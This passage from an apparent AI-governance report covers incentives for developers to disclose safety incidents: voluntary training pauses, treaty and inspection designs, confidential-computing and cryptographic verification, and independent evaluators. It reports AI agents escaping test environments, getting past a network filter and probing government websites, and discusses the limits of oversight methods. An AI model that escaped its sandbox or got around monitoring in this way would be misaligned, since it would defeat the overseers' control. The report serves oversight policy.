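The August pause followed OpenAI's internal safety framework, which already required it to pause development once a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the break-in had shown how urgent they were. Although such an advance commitment gives managers a reason to hope that tests show a lower level of danger, so that training can continue, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

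The September pause is harder to separate from disclosure. The Associated Press reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. The Press Trust of India connected it to an agent that got past a network filter on September 20. In both accounts, OpenAI itself decided to pause. The disclosure may have increased the pressure on the company, but the incidents could also have led to both the disclosure and the pause.

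In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this difference from OpenAI could put the two companies on separate release schedules as both prepared to go public. A developer that stops alone risks losing customers to one that continues, even if no regulator punishes it. By the end of August Anthropic had reported a partial pause too, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

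These cases are weak evidence that a government won't close developers that report themselves, because they cover only two companies over a few months, and the government had just shown with Fable that it could stop a model within hours. The companies also set most of the restart conditions themselves. OpenAI said it wanted more "evidence of alignment" before it went ahead with its largest run, but outsiders could not tell how much evidence would be enough.

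### A treaty that keeps existing services

Some proposals would stop the most dangerous AI development everywhere but let developers keep selling what they already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developing it with current methods could lead to human extinction.

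The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars.

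A developer could keep serving a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but could not train another at that scale. The developer and its competitors would lose the value of their future models whether or not the developer disclosed anything, so honestly declaring its chips and past training runs would not cause that loss.

A developer that keeps its existing services also has something to lose if it cheats. Suppose a secret training run would bring in $500 million even if inspectors later discovered it, and the chance of discovery is 20%. If discovery would end services worth $4 billion, the expected loss is $800 million, so the developer does better by complying. If the agreement had closed those services at the start, only the penalty for cheating would deter the developer. But a developer that expected a secret run to produce superintelligence might value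 it at far more than $800 million.

The conditions for lifting the ban are much less definite than the permission to run old models. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for a track record of several years in solving AI alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

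The plan also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep operating. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because otherwise they would need to control its use as well as further training. OpenAI's classification of Astra in August 2026 shows how difficult it would be to decide which models may keep operating. Governments would have to determine whether a model with critical cyber capabilities counts as an existing service, and its developer would have a reason to understate what it can do.

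### Developers too dangerous to continue

The main objection to a guarantee is that it could protect a developer that ought to close. If a company reports that its model repeatedly escapes from test environments and that nobody knows how to prevent it, a regulator shouldn't be bound by a promise to let the company continue. Iran's nuclear program illustrates the risk, because the machines and skills that the 2015 deal preserved later helped Iran produce uranium close to bomb grade.

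Supporters can reply that the guarantee should depend on repair. The developer would keep its permission to operate only if it stopped the affected activity, repaired the fault by a set deadline and let an outsider confirm the repair. The regulator could still close a developer that failed to do this, or one whose model crossed a danger threshold that the guarantee had listed as an exception from the start.

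Whether this condition discourages disclosure depends on what the developer knows when it reports. Suppose that 5% of serious faults cannot be repaired, and that the regulator closes only the developers with those faults. A developer that has just found a serious fault and doesn't yet know whether it can be repaired faces a 5% chance of closure. This is below the limit of about 10% in the earlier example, so it discloses. If another month of tests shows that the fault cannot be repaired, disclosure would cost the developer $10,040 million, compared with $1,048 million for concealment, so it would conceal the fault.

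One reason for short reporting deadlines, and for a guarantee that rewards early reports, is that a developer that has to report within 72 hours often won't know whether it can repair the fault. If the regulator demanded a complete analysis first, the developer would have time to find out that it can't repair the fault and would be better off not reporting it.

Even if every developer with an irreparable fault conceals it, a conditional guarantee need not leave the public worse off. Suppose 100 developers each have a serious fault, and five of the faults are irreparable. Without a guarantee, all 100 stay silent, and inspectors who discover a fifth of the faults find, on average, one of the five irreparable ones. With a guarantee, 95 developers report their faults and start repairs. If the inspectors work as before, they still find one of the five on average, and they may find more because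 they have only five silent developers to examine.

More seriously, the guarantee, like leniency, could make developers less careful. Without the guarantee, the $10 billion developer expects a serious fault to cost $1,048 million, even if it tries to hide the fault. If the guarantee lets it report the fault, repair it and continue at once, the fault costs $40 million plus the repair. The regulator can restore most of the deterrent by requiring a halt. If the halt and repairs together cost $700 million, the fault costs $740 million, which is still less than the expected cost of concealment.

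Developers will estimate *s* from how the regulator treats the first few companies that disclose, so adding conditions after a report would do as much damage as reopening a closed case. An outside evaluator could decide whether the repair has worked, provided both sides accept its judgment.

Incentives are of limited use with a developer that already knows its fault can't be fixed. Even if the regulator shut down every developer it caught concealing a fault, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 98% before the developer would lose less by disclosing. The regulator could reduce the loss from disclosure by letting the company keep selling older models. In the earlier example, the company would disclose if this kept the cost of the halt below $1,008 million, or about a tenth of its value. A company whose whole value depends on the dangerous model has no older business to keep, so the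 regulator would have to find the fault through inspections or from an employee.

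## Protecting the secrets that inspection exposes

An inspector looking for a hidden fault in a developer's logs may also see its model weights, training methods and customers' conversations, because the same systems may store them. A developer with no fault to hide could refuse the inspection to protect this information, and the inspector would find it hard to tell that refusal from one meant to hide a fault.

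### Why an honest party may refuse inspection

In the early 1930s France wanted inspectors to check any agreed limits on armies and air forces. Britain refused, largely because it was hiding how few weapons it had. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned in 1932 that some stocks had sunk to a "dangerously low level," which Britain could accept only while other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised to help defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise.

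In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this case to help explain why countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, when agreed limits could have preserved the same balance of power for less money. They argue that fear of cheating alone doesn't explain this, because countries can allow inspections. But inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own government win a war, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

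### Two conditions for an agreement

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers terms or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in weapons. The investment may take several periods to succeed, which gives the watching state time to notice. Inspectors make the watching state more likely to notice, but what they learn can also help it in a war.

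A simplified version needs only a few symbols. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring catches a cheater before it succeeds, *G* what the cheater gains if it succeeds, and *L* what it loses if caught, such as the concessions it received for complying. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, or

*p* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

This is the transparency condition. The security condition concerns the inspecting side. Let *X*(*p*) be what it could gain by exploiting everything its inspectors have learned, and *K* what it gains by keeping the agreement. *X* rises with *p* because more thorough inspection usually reveals more. The inspecting side keeps its word when

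*X*(*p*) ≤ *K*

If the inspected side expects this condition to fail, it won't let the inspectors in.

If *G* is 30, *L* is 20 and *K* is 30, monitoring has to catch at least 60% of cheating. Whether an agreement is possible depends on what else the inspectors learn.

| What inspection reveals besides cheating | *X*(*p*) | Highest safe value of *p* | Values of *p* that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
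| Nothing of value | 0 | 100% | 60% to 100% |
| Some useful secrets | 40*p* | 75% | 60% to 75% |
| Many useful secrets | 60*p* | 50% | None |

In the last row, inspectors who see enough to deter cheating also see enough to make the inspecting government break the agreement. No level of openness works, even if both governments prefer a deal and the inspected one has no plan to cheat.

The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result, that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing else of value, however tempting it is to cheat. Raising *G* from 30 to 980 raises the required *p* to 98%, but no value of *G* raises it to 100%. In their full model, a cheater under perfect monitoring would be caught at once, leaving both sides where they would have been without a deal. The deal therefore leaves neither side less secure, and it saves both the expense of arming.

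The result assumes that access has no other drawback and that inspectors don't raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but a high number would make deals harder to sustain because a state that complied might be punished anyway. They also leave out the cost of the inspections, which they consider tiny compared with the cost of an arms race. That cost might be significant for a small AI developer whose engineers spend weeks answering questions.

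The trade-off is worse for some activities than for others. A ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. The trade-off is also worse for secretive countries, since inspectors learn more where the press reports little.

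### Warships, silos and satellites

Britain, the United States and other naval powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London treaties, which capped the ships' size, total tonnage and gun caliber. The treaties restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. They could not detect a slightly overweight ship, but the Admiralty thought that any large excess would be discovered.

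Limits on armies and aircraft were harder to check from outside, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the supervision was effective. But Britain feared exposing its low stocks, and the United States worried that Japan would learn about its defenses in the Philippines. The powers agreed to no limits on either armies or aircraft.

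Soviet objections to inspectors blocked several agreements during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). American-Soviet talks on a weapons freeze failed in 1964. The two countries reached a similar agreement in 1972 through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and checked compliance mainly with satellites. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos without anyone entering the country. The Soviet Union had also largely caught up in missile numbers by 1972, which gave it another reason to accept limits.

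### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites could not reliably count intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and could be moved at night on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of any facility connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would study its permitted weapons too. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories and might have learned about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

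In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made at the same site. American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement, but they judged the monitoring good enough. In the model's terms, *p* fell somewhat and *X* fell much further.

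The Soviet position changed because political leaders came to see the military's objections mainly as a way of hiding waste and incompetence, as memoirs and Politburo records show. In the leaders' view, inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the balance of power. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

The United States turned against its own proposal once it considered Soviet visits to American plants, which is good evidence for the trade-off. Soviet behavior is harder to interpret because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing many other policies in the same years. Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements at home only because safe inspections are too weak to satisfy them.

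*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that neither government publicly alleged a serious secret violation of the INF Treaty until 26 years after it took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the case is weak evidence of how well they worked.

### Managed access in the chemical industry

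The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to AI developers' situation, because under it international inspectors enter private plants whose owners have competitors. Its rules on *managed access* let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether substances listed in the treaty are present. The host can also have inspectors pick some buildings at random to enter, instead of opening all of them. If the host closes something off, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

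A separate annex governs how information from inspections is handled afterwards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, classifies information by sensitivity and shows staff only what they need for their work. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave the organisation, and a commission handles disputes over leaks.

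The organization has carried out thousands of routine industry inspections under these rules. The main association of American chemical manufacturers supported ratification in 1997, which suggests that it considered the risk to trade secrets tolerable. But the US Senate insisted that no sample from an American site leave the country for analysis. The managed-access rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, but no country has ever requested one, so nobody knows how these rules would work with a host that had something to hide.

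In the running example, the developer could replace project names with numbers and let the inspector choose 30 of its 400 test runs. It would show her each chosen run's list of network connections but not its code. Suppose it withholds one list because the file also reveals a new training technique. A rule like the convention's would then require it to show in some other way that the run stayed inside the test network, perhaps with traffic records from its cloud provider.

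The host also has to trust the inspectors' employer. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA history that reports no proven leak of confidential inspection information since 1970. This is the agency's own account, but governments with strong reason to complain of leaks had not done so either. An international body can still be compromised when one of its members is the host's enemy, as when the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

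### Releasing only a yes or no

The sensor in the INF proposal revealed only one fact about each missile. An inspector could examine a developer's data in a similar way. Baker and colleagues describe a small group of computers whose security both sides can confirm. The developer loads its model, the inspector loads her tests, and almost nothing except the result leaves the machines.

Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers protects weights very well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, and each answer conveys at most one bit. At 10,000 answers a day, an inspector would need more than four million years to receive that much information.

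Training methods are harder to protect, because a valuable secret can be very short. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility out of a million, so a developer also needs some control over the questions. But if the developer sees them in advance, it can train the model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve a program that restricts the kinds of tests allowed while keeping the individual questions secret. The inspector may also have reasons to keep the questions secret, since a test of the information a model can provide about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

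More seriously, such tests check only what someone thought to ask about. A test could confirm that the developer declared every outside connection in March, but it would not reveal that the team had loosened the network filter unless the inspector already suspected this. Yes-or-no methods can therefore help establish that a declaration is correct, and sometimes that it is complete, but they do little to bring about full disclosure.

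An inspector who can follow up on surprises would learn more about the developer's compliance, but would also see more of its secrets. One possible compromise is to let an AI system read the developer's records inside the sealed computers and report only violations. Scher and Thiergart call AI-assisted verification under-explored and say it depends on favorable progress in both capability and safety. After the break-outs of 2026, a developer might reasonably hesitate to give an AI system access to all its secrets.

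### Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs

*Confidential computing* is the most developed technology for this kind of inspection. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, and the hardware produces a signed record of the software it loaded. Someone elsewhere can check that record before sending anything. Nvidia's Blackwell chips protect model weights, prompts and outputs during use, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

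The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have run a pilot in which each party could inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks regulators could apply this approach at scale today. He considers it probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from a country such as the United States or China.

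The technology has another weakness when the party under inspection owns the computers. Companies developed it mainly for customers who rent machines and don't trust the cloud provider's software or staff. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used version, explains that the design still relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to tamper with the hardware, and a developer with its own data center is that host. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that the signed record doesn't show where a machine is, so a dishonest operator could produce a valid record from a computer in its own workshop. It proposes adding a second signature from the cloud provider, which would help only with developers that rent their computers.

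Cryptographers are trying to remove the need to trust hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a set of weights, which prevents it from switching models later. The auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them without showing the weights. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the benchmark covered. Checking it took under half a second. The proof applies to the finished model because proving the entire training process still takes too much computation to be practical.

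Proofs about a model's daily use also take a lot of computing time. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They propose checking only samples of the computation, which is much faster but provides statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

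*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center as *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal it. An auditor could later pick a hash and ask for the data behind it, and a sealed facility would check that data. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. In the running example, a hash of the outgoing traffic in March would have prevented the developer from rewriting that record later, but an auditor would still have had to select that hash for the data to be checked.

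| Method | What it keeps secret | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Whatever the host covers or removes | Routine in the chemical industry; untested in a challenge inspection |
| Sensors and analysis that report only banned items | Designs and substances that the treaty permits | Established in arms control |
| Confidential computing | Weights, tests and customer data | On the market and piloted with a frontier developer; weak against an owner who tampers with the hardware |
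| Zero-knowledge proofs about a finished model | Weights and training data | Research; tested on models of up to 13 billion weights |
| Hashes of all data center traffic | Everything except the items an auditor selects | Design; Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months |
| Measuring the current that a chip draws | Code and data | Laboratory; *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200 |
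| Neutral data center overseen by both sides | Everything except the result | Proposal |

### Weights, training methods and customer data

A national regulator doesn't sell AI models, so it has less to gain from a developer's secrets than an enemy state has from military ones. The bigger risks for the developer are leaks, inspectors who later join a competitor, and other agencies that want the information for different purposes.

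The risk of exposing secrets can outweigh the benefits of inspection even for a developer that has no incidents to report. Suppose joining an inspection regime is worth $60 million to a developer, and losing its model weights would cost it $10 billion. If inspection creates a 1% chance of that loss, the expected cost is $100 million and the developer refuses. If better protection reduces the chance to 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $10 million and the developer joins. Raising the penalty for concealment would not change its decision, because it has no incidents to conceal.

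Better protection of trade secrets also makes a refusal stronger evidence of concealment. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are concealing something, and all 20 refuse inspection, citing trade secrets. If 40 honest developers refuse for the same reason, only a third of the refusals come from concealers. If managed access and sealed computers persuade 35 of those 40 to accept, the share rises to 80%. The inspector can then reasonably treat a refusal as grounds for investigation.

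Model weights are the most valuable of these secrets, since a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. But an inspector rarely needs a copy, because she can test the model on the developer's own machines, under limits on how much data may leave the building. To investigate the March intrusion, she would need the logs and perhaps a chance to rerun the test, but not a copy of the weights.

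Training methods can leak without anyone stealing a file, because an expert who reads the right page of code may remember the idea. Harack points out that people can check that a program retains nothing, which they can't do with a human inspector. Secrecy agreements and restrictions on later employment help, and they can be temporary because methods in this field become outdated quickly. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centers much less sensitive than a declaration of what the computers did, which would contain the weights and the algorithms. An inspector could therefore start with chip counts and network records, and ask for code only when those are inconsistent.

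A skipped evaluation is harder to investigate without exposing methods. The evidence is likely to be in meeting notes and messages, where staff discuss the launch date and the next training technique in the same paragraph. The developer could black out the technical passages, but an inspector would have to trust that it had not also blacked out the decision to skip the test. A reviewer whom both sides accept could compare the redacted version with the original.

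Customers' conversations raise a different problem, because customers may have been promised that nobody else will read them. A regulator investigating misuse of a model could begin with counts and automated searches, then read only the conversations they flag. Some developers and cloud companies are also working on services in which even the provider cannot read what customers type. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites work by Microsoft and Anthropic and describes such services as "becoming operationally feasible." If the provider keeps no readable record, an inspector has little to examine, and the provider has an innocent reason for not knowing about misuse. This difficulty usually doesn't arise with break-outs during internal testing, because the tests involve few or no customers.

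### Can preparation make inspection acceptable?

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the loss of secrecy from inspecting large-scale AI training could fall to levels that governments accepted in nuclear arms control. For each objection that negotiators raised, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar or greater one. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all of them declared their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments also let inspectors work near secret centrifuge designs, which is a precedent for companies that may not want strangers near their chips. Under New START, a later American-Russian treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their shape.

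The argument depends on engineers developing secure ways to check chips without exposing data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can later expand. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, though the paper doesn't present its conclusions as OpenAI's.

Work since 2023 partly supports the first condition. In a 2025 working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But they also concluded that a determined state could probably get around the methods that rely on chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The pilot with Anthropic shows that confidential testing works between willing parties, which is a much easier case than inspecting a suspected cheater.

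The nuclear comparison is weakest for secrets that can be lost through a glimpse or a copy. An inspector beside a covered warhead can't carry it away, but someone with brief access to a computer that stores a model might copy it. Centrifuge designs are a closer equivalent. A. Q. Khan took some from the Netherlands in the 1970s, but he did so as a contractor's employee rather than an inspector, and governments continued to accept inspectors at enrichment plants. Inspections can also expose secrets other than the ones being inspected. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who come to check computing capacity and learn how a data center's security system works.

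Another objection is that nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check such measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. This matters less for a rule about the size of a training run, because inspectors can count chips, than for a rule that a model must be safe. Protecting the data from a safety test doesn't help if experts disagree about what the result means.

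*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. The harder these uses are to tell apart, the more inspectors have to see, and the more widely a country uses the technology, the more secrets an inspection could expose. General-purpose AI is widely used and its civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, so the paper predicts that agreements to control all of it will fail. It gives better odds to a limit on developing superintelligence, because that work would probably look different from ordinary AI work and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Countries could reduce the exposure further by keeping the largest training clusters away from military computers. Scher and Thiergart recommend the same separation for AI data centers in general.

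Baker's case is therefore stronger for a national regulator inspecting a company than for rival states inspecting each other. The regulator can use existing confidential computing, and a court can punish an inspector who leaks. For rival states, the technical preparation that Baker called for is unfinished, and each state has intelligence services that could attack the equipment.

The second preparation can begin with existing technology. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors, spread to all declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s and extended to undeclared ones only in the 1990s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a similarly modest start for data centers, with inspectors checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. A national regulator could start with the network records of isolated test systems,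 which would reveal a break-out but contain little about training methods and usually nothing about customers.

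## Independent evaluators and employees as sources of information

A break-out recorded in a test system's network records is exposed only if the person who reads them reports it. The probability of discovery, *p*, is therefore the chance that an inspector finds a concealed incident multiplied by the chance that she reports it once found. If she finds half the concealed incidents but reports only a fifth of those, *p* falls from 50% to 10%, and the penalty needed to deter concealment becomes nine times as large.

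Whether an independent evaluator reports what she finds depends largely on who appointed her, pays her and approves what she publishes. These arrangements also affect what the developer tells her. A developer can speak more freely to an evaluator who needs its permission to publish, so the evaluators who learn the most may also face the tightest limits on what they can tell the public.

### When factories hire their own auditors

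Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit by an outside firm. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment in which they and the state's pollution regulator changed this for a random 233 of 473 factories.

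For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff went back to some of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The other 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

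The factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread among factories. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts.

The experiment changed appointment, payment and checking at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But a simple calculation suggests why they might work well together. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a client and thinks there is a 60% chance of losing the client after an unfavorable report. Honesty then costs the auditor $6 million on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and the auditor would then lose the client and pay a fine, the fine has to exceed $50 million for honesty to be cheaper. If the client can't choose its auditor, an honest report costs no future fees, and even a small fine is enough. But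 without repeat measurements, an auditor could still invent the readings to save effort.

AI evaluators would be harder to check in this way. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model tends to escape from its test network. Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes licensed AI evaluators, says the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. CNBC (2026) reported that METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

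### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to assess the risk of default. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency, so the agencies competed by being lenient. The losses came years later and fell mostly on others. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this leniency, and Scholl expects that government licensing would not prevent it among AI evaluators that developers choose and pay.

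Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but there is evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) covers a period in the early 1970s when bond issuers paid Moody's but investors still paid S&P. S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

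Scholl also objects to assigning evaluators at random, which would stop banks or developers from shopping for a lenient inspector but would also remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment provides a partial answer, because the researchers rewarded auditors for accuracy instead of letting them compete for clients. Such rewards work only if someone can establish the correct answer, which may take years or never happen for a catastrophic AI risk.

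### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much they can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels," which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions.

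The third column of the table applies the levels to the running example.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | What the developer might have to show | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Properties of a particular system, mostly from company information | The model and its own account of the March test | Best existing practice; the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
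| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Logs of all 400 test runs, the history of changes to the filter, and staff to interview | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions | Outside records that confirm the list of runs | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Evidence that would expose forged or missing logs | Not yet feasible |

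An AAL-1 audit could easily miss the loosened filter, because the auditor would learn of it only if the developer mentioned it. At AAL-2, the auditor has a good chance of finding it in the change history or hearing about it from an engineer. But a determined developer could still delete the entry and keep the engineer off the interview list, which the highest level is meant to rule out.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors. They also want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Readers would have learned little about the test network in March from a February audit, because the team had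 loosened the filter by then.

Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in expanding the field. They also know from experience what developers refuse to show.

### Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in

Outside evaluators have usually had little time with a new model. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed with OpenAI that it would get five business days to test Astra before its release, but it got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that 20 are often necessary. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they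 left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged "employee-like access." Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI said days later they should have "editorial independence."

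Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over publication in the following weeks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

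The table shows what the companies and evaluators had announced by December. A dash marks something they had not made clear.

| Evaluator | Access | Who pays the evaluator | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge them in public |
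| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as announced in September; more limited at first | Anthropic | More limited than METR's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | — | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies | — |
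| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | — | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | No payment; OpenAI covers the computing | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
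| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | — | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR, in the third tier, also has access like an employee's. The tiers let Anthropic get to know evaluators before sharing its most valuable secrets with them. But they also give new evaluators a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, since it decides whether they move up.

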